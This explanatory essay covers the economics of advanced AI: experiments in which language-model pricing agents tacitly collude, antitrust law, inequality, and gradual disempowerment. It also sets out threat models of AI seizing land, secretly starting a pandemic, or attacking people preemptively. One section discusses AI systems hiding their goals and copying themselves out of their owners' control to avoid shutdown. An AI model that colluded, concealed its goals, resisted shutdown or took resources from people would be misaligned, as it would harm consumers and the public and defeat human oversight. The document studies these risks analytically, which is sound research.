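These results assume that AI systems spread by keeping resources. If developers and customers instead decide which systems to copy, they can choose generous ones, and competition would then benefit people.

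### Would AI buyers compete or collude?

The AI systems bidding for the person could also choose not to outbid each other. If A and B both offered 2 and took turns hiring, each would gain 13 every other time instead of nothing. Either could hire the person every time by offering 3, but the other would probably respond by offering more. Keeping pay low is therefore better for both if they care enough about future profits. Economists call this tacit collusion when rivals do it without an agreement.

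Most experiments have tested the same temptation among sellers, who can keep prices high together or undercut each other. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets in which four firms sold similar products. Each firm was run by the cheapest model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with little or no chance to reason before answering. Lee told each model to maximise its long-run profit, and did not mention rivals' strategies or let the firms communicate. The models set prices for 200 rounds and could see the last 20.

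Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the firms' combined profit was 2.05. If three firms charged 2.05, the fourth could raise its short-run profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting them at 1.50, while each rival's profit would fall to 0.08. The table shows the average share of the possible extra profit from collusion that the firms captured over 20 runs.

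| Models running the four firms | Average price | Extra profit captured | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

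The GPT firms made low profits because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, not because the firms were competing. Customers were worse off than they would have been under successful collusion.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices quickly. After the first 30 rounds, though, they cut their prices only about a fifth of the time when a rival newly undercut them. DeepSeek undercut rivals more often and earned the most in mixed markets. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average, and that difference was not significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

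More sellers can help, though. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar markets with an open-weight DeepSeek model whose instructions set how far ahead it should plan. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two far-sighted sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four DeepSeek firms charged about 13% more than the competitive price, close to the 11% here, but the four Claude firms charged over 40% more. The number of competitors is therefore not enough to predict whether they will collude.

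Some differences between sellers also reduced collusion. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one of two sellers was short-sighted, and 7% above it when one could see less market data. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly reduced collusion, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's prices.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that AI sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight could curb the collusion, but pressure to make sales sometimes kept prices high anyway.

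Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions influenced GPT-5 mini. But *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of firms deciding how much to produce, and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion while a written ban did not.

Some evidence comes from real markets, mostly involving simpler software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, describes the size of the threat elsewhere as still disputed.

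None of these experiments had AI buyers bidding for human work. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) comes closer, because its algorithms set prices and bid for advertising space. Its theory predicts that two colluding sellers would both bid as little as possible for that space. Their costs would fall, and under some conditions customers would pay lower prices too. But whoever sold the advertising space would lose out, much like a worker whose possible employers refuse to bid against each other. Researchers could test directly whether AI employers hold down wages this way by reversing Lee's market, so that four AI employers set wages and people choose where to work.

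### What competition law can do about it

Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act, and agreements between employers to hold down pay can break the same law. But these violations require an agreement. *Lexgo's Agentic AI* explains that charging similar prices is not unlawful in itself, although deliberately signalling prices to rivals can be. Lee's firms never communicated, so companies that used such agents in a real market might not break the law, even if their customers paid nearly as much as they would to a cartel.

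Price-fixing cases are easier to bring when competitors share software or data. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), hotel guests accused Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through a shared pricing program. The hotels allegedly gave it private data on their prices and bookings and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. They allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no plausible agreement between the hotels. The appeals court disagreed and let the case continue, without deciding whether the accusations were true.

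*Arnold & Porter's Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) points out that another federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels less than a year earlier. According to *TLT's CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, British regulators opened an investigation into the same kind of arrangement in March 2026, looking at whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool.

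A language model could play the same role as the hotels' software. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad described two competitors that give confidential data to the same model and follow its price recommendations. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said this could be illegal if each company understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. Three companies supply most AI agents, so many competitors may end up using the same model.

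One remedy is to limit the data. Glad described a November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, that requires the company to use rental data at least 12 months old. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues give this approach some support, since collusion weakened when one seller had less data, but the researchers did not test what happens when everyone's data is old.

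Glad also considered agents that coordinate with a competitor's agents. In his view, the intent lies in the human decision to use and rely on the system, so a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its model. That reasoning works when an agent acts for a person or company, but if an AI system owned its own assets and colluded for its own goals, there might be no person behind it to prosecute.

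## What could people offer besides work?

People can buy things without working. A retired couple might live on dividends, rent from a spare flat and a state pension, none of which is pay for current work. If AI systems came to do every job more cheaply than people, everyone else would need an income like this too, unless they could find customers who still wanted a person to do the work. Either way, somebody would need a reason to pay them even when AI systems could supply each other.

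### Services that people want from a person

Some customers pay for a service partly because a person provides it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this to become a luxury market. Once machines can make a perfect scarf for almost nothing, a hand-knitted one is valuable because it shows that somebody spent time on it. Live theatre keeps its appeal because the actors can fail and can only be in one place at a time.

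Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive when the stakes are high. He imagines an AI system that uses vast amounts of compute to treat illness, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked a human touch. Both views could be right, since people might still prefer human actors long after they stop preferring human doctors.

But nearly all the buyers of these services are people, which limits what the work can earn. Suppose 100 people make a living by teaching, entertaining and caring for one another. They have $100,000 between them and spend all of it each month, 80% on each other's services and 20% on food and electricity from automated firms that buy nothing from them. Everyone has a job, but $20,000 leaves the group in the first month, and a fifth of what remains leaves each month after that. After a year they have about $7,000.

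Raising their prices would not help, because the other members of the group would have to pay the higher prices. If they cut prices, their money would buy as many lessons and performances as before, but less food.

Now suppose that some of the 100 own shares in the automated firms and receive a total of $20,000 a month in dividends. The dividends replace the money that leaves the group, so it can keep spending $100,000 a month, of which $80,000 goes to its own members for their work. Even a singer who owns no shares can get part of her income from the AI economy if the shareholders, or people they pay, like her singing. But this money reaches the group only because some of its members own shares.

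### Checking results and taking the blame

AI firms might pay people directly to check their systems' work. Catalini and colleagues argue that more compute keeps reducing the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of having a person check the result depends on human time and experience, so checking becomes the scarce part of the job. Anyone can judge a picture in seconds, but an expert needs much longer to judge the design of a bridge. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Catalini and colleagues expect doctors and engineers to earn their living by examining and guaranteeing what AI produces.

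AI systems could also check each other's work, but they might miss the same errors. Suppose an AI engineer gets 50 out of 1,000 designs wrong. An AI checker that catches 90% of the faulty designs lets 5 through. If the checker makes similar mistakes to the engineer and catches only 20%, it lets 40 through, and the buyer may not realise it.

This is a good reason to want a different kind of checker, which for now often means a person. But people miss errors too, and a buyer will choose whichever checker catches the most errors for the money. The argument also assumes that the work has to satisfy people. An AI system with its own goals would not need a person to judge whether the steel it bought was good enough for its factory.

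Catalini and colleagues point out two ways human checkers could lose their position even while demand for them is high. Engineers learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work early in their careers, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will become experts. Existing experts also produce training data every time they correct an AI system, which helps it replace them. An expert who refused to make corrections would lose pay without saving the job, because others would supply the data. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could practise on simulated cases instead of learning on the job. That might produce more experts, but it would not stop their corrections from training AI.

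They also expect AI agents to pay for reliable facts, for example from Bloomberg or Consumer Reports, because agents will care about data and ignore persuasion. That assumption fits poorly with the experiments in which language models favoured product adverts written by AI. Some of the data could also come from sensors, which would earn their owners money but not necessarily create work.

Guaranteeing a result takes money as well as skill, because whoever guarantees a bridge must be able to pay if it collapses. Catalini and colleagues think that a few firms with large reserves may come to dominate this business and hire the best experts. Much of the income would then go to the firms' owners. If the law let AI systems own assets, they could sell guarantees too.

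People would keep the role of checking work for longer if the law required a human to sign off on it and face punishment for negligence. Catalini and colleagues argue that strict liability and compulsory insurance would create demand for checking. People would then be selling something that depends on a government's power to make rules.

### Permission

A government with the power to forbid data centres can charge for permission to build them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share the gains from AI, including state-issued permits for compute and robots. AI companies, or AI systems that owned property, would buy these permits. They couldn't get this permission from another AI system as long as human governments could enforce their laws.

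The price a country can charge for a permit depends on where else the buyer can go. Suppose a data centre would earn $50 million a year in one country and $45 million in another that charges nothing for a permit. The first country can charge at most $5 million a year, because above that the owner would earn more in the second.

Philip Trammell expects this limit to tighten. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that factories now depend on skilled workers nearby, but that robot factories could go almost anywhere. Owners could also move their wealth faster just by putting new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade of investing only in the other country to have twice as much there. At 100% a year, it takes one year.

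Countries could avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on a common charge. The money would still go to governments, so people would benefit only if their governments shared it with them.

### Owning what AI systems use

Someone who owns land or part of a power station can earn money from AI without being better than AI at anything. (A later section asks whether AI systems would respect such claims.) Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year and each gets 1. With AI, the economy grows to 10,000 units. Wages fall to zero, but people own 10% of the economy and AI systems own the rest. People's total income is now 1,000 units, ten times what it was. If they own equal shares, each gets 10 units. But anyone who owns nothing gets no income, however much the economy grows.

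Actual ownership is far from equal. In early 2026, the poorer half of American households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds and the next 40% held 11.6%, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), which uses data from the US central bank. That leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. The table shows what would happen if the 100 people in the example owned their part of the economy in these proportions.

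| Group | Share of what people own | Income per person (1 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10 people | 87.3% | 87 |
| Next 40 people | 11.6% | 2.9 |
| Poorest 50 people | 1.1% | 0.22 |

The average income is still 10, but the poorest half are on average 78% worse off than before. The economy would have to grow about 450-fold for their average income to get back to 1. Many of them would not benefit even then, because 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022, according to Trammell.

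People also own things other than shares, and total wealth is slightly less concentrated than share ownership. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that the top 1%'s share is the highest since records began in 1989, and that the bottom half has 2.3%. If the poorest 50 people in the example together had 2.3%, each would get 0.46.

Income inequality, by contrast, fell slightly between the Federal Reserve's last two surveys, and the median family's income rose by 7% after inflation, according to *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Unequal ownership of capital matters less while most families can live on their pay.

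### Which assets would pay?

Growiec and colleagues expect that almost all income will eventually go to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots. In their model, AI software improves quickly but can do nothing without hardware, which takes longer to build. AI systems could eventually make this hardware for each other, so owning today's chips would not provide an income for long. Trammell notes that most equipment loses its value within a decade or two. To remain owners, people would have to keep reinvesting part of what they earned.

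Trammell expects company shares to do well, especially shares in new firms built around AI. He is much less optimistic about ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house in Kansas City does not help anyone build robots, and the very rich will not want to live in it.

People could offer land, which AI systems can't make much more of. But the owners of land and other natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell thinks land could eventually earn nearly all income if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. That may take a long time, and anyone who had to sell their land to buy food in the meantime would miss out.

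### How unequal could wealth become?

Trammell argues that, in the past, building up capital tended to limit its own effect on inequality. Someone with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As rich people bought more machines, each machine earned less and the workers who used them became more valuable. Once robots can do the work, extra machines no longer need extra workers, and nothing pushes wages back up.

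Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Since shares will probably gain more value than houses, Trammell suggests that the income figure could settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

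He thinks it could go even higher, because rich people tend to save more and earn better returns. They can also invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

The same arithmetic would apply to AI systems that owned assets. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and people spend half of their returns while AI systems reinvest everything. If people start with 10% of the economy, they own about 4.5% of it after ten years. Their income is still 2.6 times what it was at the start, so a shrinking share would not make them poorer unless AI systems drove up the price of things people need.

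People without assets can end up worse off even when the economy does well. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes a model in which automation raises output, total consumption and total wages. In one scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth still consume less than they would have without automation. But stopping automation with a tax would reduce total consumption by about 15%.

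Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are giving everyone some capital or paying everyone a basic income from taxes on capital. Restrepo similarly suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns. In Growiec and colleagues' model, people in a country are equally well off whether the income they miss out on goes to foreign investors or to AI systems that own themselves.

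### Will AI firms always need human customers?

A customer is only worth having if the money comes from somewhere other than the seller. This weakens one argument for a limit on how much AI systems could trade with each other rather than with people, which is that firms would have nobody to sell to if most people had no money. People who argue this are treating spending power as something people can offer in itself.

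Suppose an automated firm makes a coat for $60 and sells it for $100. If the customer earned that $100 elsewhere, the firm makes a $40 profit. A customer with no wages, assets or benefits can't buy the coat unless someone gives them the money. If the firm gives them the $100, it gets the money back but loses a coat that cost $60 to make, just as if it had given the coat away. The same is true if all firms pay into a fund for customers, because together they are still giving away their goods. They might do this out of kindness or because a tax forced them to, but they would not profit from it.

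Firms can also sell to each other, as they do in Critch's production web. Suppose people buy 60 of every 100 units an economy produces, and firms buy the other 40 as machines and buildings. If people lose their income, the economy can gradually switch to producing 100 units of chips, power stations and robots for firms and AI systems. Restrepo suggests that compute could be used for work such as mastering fusion energy or protecting Earth from asteroids. Somebody has to want these things, but that could be a few thousand rich owners or AI systems with their own goals.

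Consumer spending is already concentrated among high earners. CBS News reports an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, that the top 10% of earners accounted for nearly half of it in the second quarter of 2025. The other 90% still spend too much for most firms to ignore.

The argument that firms need people as customers is stronger in the short run. A supermarket can't quickly switch to selling computer chips, so if millions of people suddenly lost their wages, many firms would lose money too. Their owners might then support payments to the public to keep sales up. But they would have less reason to do so as more of the economy produced things for other firms and AI systems.

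## What would being left out of trade do to human welfare?

If AI systems stopped buying from people, most people would lose their wages, but that would not necessarily ruin them. The harm would depend on whether they also lost their other income, their political power and the means of staying alive. Many pensioners have a good income without working. In some oil-rich monarchies, people have a good income but little say in how their country is run. Small children have no income or vote, and they survive because other people feed them.

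There are four main outcomes, and several of them could happen at once.

| Outcome | What people lose | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless separation | Only the chance to trade with AI systems | AI systems leave people's land, energy and tools alone, and people can still supply each other |
| Outbidding | Buying power, and in the worst case the means to survive | AI systems or their owners want things people need, and nobody can make much more of them |
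| Loss of power | Influence over governments and firms, and later perhaps income | Governments and firms can get money, work and security without most people |
| Dispossession | Property, and perhaps their lives | Taking what people own costs less than buying it or doing without it |

### When separation does no harm

Suppose a farming town produces 10 meals a day for each person. AI systems appear nearby, but they buy nothing from the town and leave its land and power supply alone. The town still produces as much food as before, so it is no worse off, as Mohseni grants.

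The outcome would be different if the town had first come to depend on AI. Suppose it spends 20 years buying cheap tractors and medicines from automated firms, while its own workshops close and nobody learns to run them. If the firms then stop selling to the town, it can't simply go back to 10 meals a day. If Timothy B. Lee's guess is right, recovery could take decades for the most complicated goods, such as chips.

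*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people could become this dependent. Firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which could be years before it does. And once human customers have little to spend, markets may stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Separation is therefore harmless only if AI systems leave people alone and people either have kept an economy that works without AI or have time to rebuild one.

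### Outbidding, and the price of a phone

People can also become poorer without anyone breaking a law or making a threat, if somebody richer wants the same things. Memory chips are a current example, because phones and laptops need the same kinds of chips as AI data centres.

AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market research firm IDC that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

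Part of this rise in the average price comes from a change in which phones are sold. IDC's analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) reported in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that memory cost more than four times as much as a year earlier and that phone makers were dropping their cheapest models. If a company sells equal numbers of $100 and $500 phones and then drops the $100 one, its average price rises from $300 to $500 even though no phone costs more. But IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%.

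The loss of cheap phones probably matters more for welfare than the average price. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. It expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% that year, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. Richer customers mostly pay the higher price, while many poorer ones keep an old phone or go without. Sales have already begun to fall, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that quarter's record drop mainly to memory costs.

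The companies buying these chips belong to people and sell services to people, so AI systems are not bidding for themselves. The shortage should also end, because firms can build more memory factories. Gangwar reports that IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, although AI and servers will probably get the new capacity first.

Land is a more serious problem because nobody can make much more of it. In his essay on wages for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett describes how a large enough population of AI systems could push up the price of land by using it for computer hardware. Food would then become too expensive for some workers. Landowners would gain from the higher price, so people without land would suffer most.

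Cheap AI-made goods would not necessarily make up for this. Suppose a family has $2,000 a month and spends $800 of it on food and energy. If those prices triple, the same food and energy cost $2,400, which the family can't afford even if everything else is free. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future like this, in which entertainment is abundant but people struggle to pay for necessities, and call it absolute disempowerment.

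### Why governments might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system planning to take over. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because both need people to function. A ruler who lets the population starve eventually runs out of taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove the need for people and make economies and governments harder for them to steer.

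Schooling shows how this might change a government's budget. Suppose a course costs the state $10,000 per student and adds $50,000 to each student's lifetime earnings. With a 30% tax on earnings, the state gets back $15,000, a gain of $5,000. If competition from AI cuts the extra earnings to $10,000, the state gets back only $3,000, a loss of $7,000. It could still pay for the course because voters want it or because education is good for people.

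Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials and judges can use discretion when applying a law would be cruel. Automated police and government offices might do neither. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they start, which would weaken protest as the public's last resort.

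Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would keep people fed, but it could make this imbalance worse. Citizens would depend on the state for everything, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare would depend even more on having a government that wants to serve them.

People might lose influence while living very well. Their incomes could keep growing through shares or state payments while AI systems made more and more of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own goals. Someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and free time might be happy with this arrangement, but could still lose those things later because people would have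 little power to stop conditions getting worse.

### The intelligence curse and the evidence from oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about "powerful actors", such as states and large companies. These actors invest in ordinary people because they get something back, usually taxes or profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI provides the money and the security, both reasons weaken. Even if parents always want human teachers, Drago and Laine argue, somebody still needs a reason to fund the school.

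They named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil needs enough workers to get the oil to a port, but it has less need for a well-educated population to tax. The evidence is mixed, as four of their examples show.

| Country | Dependence on resources | How people have fared |
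|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% of state revenue comes from oil | A national fund holds more than $300,000 per person |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | About a third of state revenue comes from mining | An estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Oman | Slightly over $8,000 in resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
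| Equatorial Guinea | About the same as Oman | Infant mortality fell from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |

Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, so the share alone can't explain the difference between them. But Norway's government has far more money per person, and Congo has been through devastating wars. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are easier to compare because both were very poor in the 1970s, had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Oman expanded its public services quickly, while the president's circle in Equatorial Guinea kept most of the money.

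Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats in oil states build welfare systems when they have reason to fear a revolt. Norway took another route. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had a capable civil service and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

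These cases suggest that people can do well even when their government doesn't need their work, if they have some other power over it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also point out that a ruler who gives in once can go back to repression. The remaining option is democracy, and Norway's example suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives.

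Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out. If they are right, the outcome may be worse than in even the worst oil states. But AI could also make a country much richer per person than mining has made Congo, and looking after everyone would then take a smaller share of the country's income.

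There are other reasons to doubt that governments would abandon people. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But the comparison is imperfect, since workers pay for most of those pensions and expect to draw one themselves someday. Drago and Laine agree that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time. They argue that incentives eventually prevail, citing, among other evidence, the historian Ian Morris's account of how farming, and later industry, changed what societies valued. Those changes usually took generations, so they are weak evidence of what would happen within a few decades of AI replacing most workers.

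*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for some essential tasks, those people would keep some leverage. A political backlash could also interrupt progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend part of their growing wealth on preventing a backlash, for example by lobbying governments and shaping public opinion.

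### When taking is cheaper than trading

The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. It doesn't show that buying what people produce, such as meals, is better than taking the resources they use to produce it, such as their kitchens.

Suppose an AI system could use a village's land to produce 20 units of output a year. It could leave the villagers there, buy their services and gain 5 units a year. It could lease the land for 8 units a year and gain 12, and the villagers would move away. Or it could seize the land at a one-time cost of 100 units, including any damage, guards and the risk of punishment.

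| What the AI system does | Gain over 10 years | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the village alone | 0 | 0 |
| Buys the villagers' services | 50 | 100 |
| Leases the land | 120 | 240 |
| Seizes the land | 100 | 300 |

For an AI system, buying services from the village is better than having nothing to do with it, as the theory predicts. Leasing the land is better still, but a system that plans 20 years ahead gains most by seizing it. If seizure cost 200 units instead of 100, leasing would be the best choice over both periods. The villagers' safety therefore depends much more on the cost of attacking them than on the value of their work.

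A threat can hurt the villagers even if the AI system never carries it out. Over 20 years, the system would gain 300 by seizing the land and the same by leasing it for 5 units a year, so it has no reason to pay more. The villagers would accept 5 instead of 8, because otherwise they would lose the land and get nothing. An outsider would see an ordinary lease that both sides had signed.

A group can trade with people and still take from them. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale and also took most of their land.

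Barnett argues that theft and violence would be bad choices for most AI systems if good laws let them own property and sign contracts. A paperclip-making AI system that tried either could be imprisoned or shut down, and then it would make no more paperclips. Barnett thinks the vast majority of AI systems with goals of their own would have no compelling reason to harm people under such laws. He makes an exception for systems that want to steal or destroy for its own sake, which he expects to be rare.

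He also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war between rational parties results from failed bargaining, because fighting wastes resources that the two sides could have shared. In the village example, seizing the land wastes 100 units, so there is always some rent that both sides would prefer to a fight, though it could be very low.

Steven Byrnes answered in the comments on Barnett's essay that some harmful acts leave no room for bargaining. Suppose an AI system could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, times what it had before, so an AI system that cared only about expected wealth would go ahead. It couldn't offer people a deal first without revealing its plan. If it did demand money and people paid, it or another AI system could make a bigger demand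 five minutes later.

In this example, the gamble is no longer worth taking once the chance of getting caught is above 50%. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing for AI systems that human police and courts can catch and punish. He limits his example to a system with roughly human abilities, and a much more capable one might face little risk of getting caught.

### Would people be cheap to support?

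The case for optimism is stronger if AI makes the economy grow enormously. Suppose people need 100 units a year to live well, in an economy that produces 1,000. Supporting them takes 10% of output. If the economy grows to 100,000 and their needs stay at 100, supporting them takes only 0.1%. A tiny tax could pay for that, as could charity from a few owners or an AI system that cared about people only slightly.

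This assumes that the prices of what people need don't rise. Suppose half of the 100 units go on food and housing, and their prices rise as fast as the economy grows because AI systems compete for the same land. Food and housing would then cost 5,000, while everything else would still cost 50. Supporting people would take about 5% of the economy instead of 0.1%. A government could still afford this if it were willing, but people living on their savings couldn't afford the higher prices.

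Mohseni replies that even if an AI system would give up little by leaving resources to people, that doesn't give it a reason to do so. If better technology lets a paperclip-making AI system produce 100 times as many paperclips per acre, it gives up 100 times as many paperclips for every acre it leaves to people, even if people's share of the economy has become tiny.

The argument that an AI with no need of people would leave them alone therefore assumes that the AI has a goal it can finish, so that it eventually has no use for more land, or that it can get everything it wants in places where nobody lives, or that it cares about people at least a little. An AI with none of these traits would leave people their land only while somebody could make taking it, or outbidding them for it, not worthwhile.

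The same question applies to the people who own or control AI systems. An AI system with no goals of its own could still buy up farmland for its owner, or run a government that no longer needs taxpayers. Drago and Laine suggest that very rich owners might want to colonise Mars or excavate the oceans. Such projects could use as much land, energy and material as an AI system whose goal was to make paperclips.

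## Could law, ownership or early agreements protect people?

A pensioner could not defend her flat and savings by force against a large company. She keeps them because a company that took them would face the police and the courts. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson thinks the same arrangement could protect people from far more capable AI systems.

Hanson compares this future to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and a place where nobody will rob them. They don't need the locals to share their values. Similarly, Hanson says people could live on "retirement income" from their property if AI systems obeyed a law that protected it and also used that law to keep the peace among themselves.

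The plan protects only what people already own, and it doesn't stop AI systems from lawfully outbidding people for land. But it could work even with unaligned AI systems, if they had their own reasons to obey the law.

### How trade could make peace worthwhile

AI systems currently have no legal rights, and their owners may switch them off or retrain them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this gives an AI system with its own goals a reason to attack people before they can stop it, and that people who expect this have a reason to attack first. In the paper's example, each side can either ignore the other or try to disempower it permanently.

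| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the AI | People 3,000, AI 3,000 | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | People 1,000, AI 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. The cap-swapping game works the same way, but with far lower stakes. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to sue in.

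Courts can enforce smaller contracts, though. An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right, which companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property.

Suppose each contract is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. An attack ends all trade, while one contract can follow another. After 1,667 contracts, each side has gained more than 5,000, so trading has become the better choice.

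This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. If each side values the next contract at d times the present one, an endless series is worth

3 ÷ (1 − d)

This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one contract a day, each side has to value gains a year away at about 80% of gains today. With one contract a month, the figure is over 99%. Trade therefore protects people better when it is frequent and AI systems are patient.

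The two sides also must not know which contract will be their last. If they did, each would do better to attack before it, and since each could foresee the other's attack, each would want to attack earlier still.

Even endless trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, and both must decide at the start whether to trade or attack. Trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AI systems rights before the systems become dangerous. People would be giving up profit they could have taken by force, which would be a convincing sign that they meant to cooperate.

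Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between groups of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had roughly equal abilities, so the results may not apply to trade between people and a much more capable AI system.

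Salib and Goldstein exclude the most powerful systems from their argument. Such a system could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and would gain nothing from trading with them, so giving it legal rights would not change its behaviour. "We are dead either way," they write. Like Noah Smith, they also exclude AI systems that are short of energy, which people need too.

In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The paper's authors replied that people might keep some advantage at work, and that industries that are slow to automate can take up a growing share of the economy as other goods get cheaper. These are reasons to think people might still have an income, but AI systems could still reinvest more of theirs and gradually come to own most of the economy.

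### Would freedom make AI systems more honest?

Barnett supports similar rights mainly because they would give AI systems less need to deceive people. If people switch off any AI system found to have goals of its own, a system with such goals will try to hide them, and it might also try to copy itself to computers outside its owner's control. It would have less reason to do either if it could earn money openly and spend it on those goals.

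He thinks people would lose little by granting these rights if alignment turned out to be easy, since an aligned AI system could give its earnings back to the people it cared about. He would also keep some controls on AI systems and would not grant every right they asked for.

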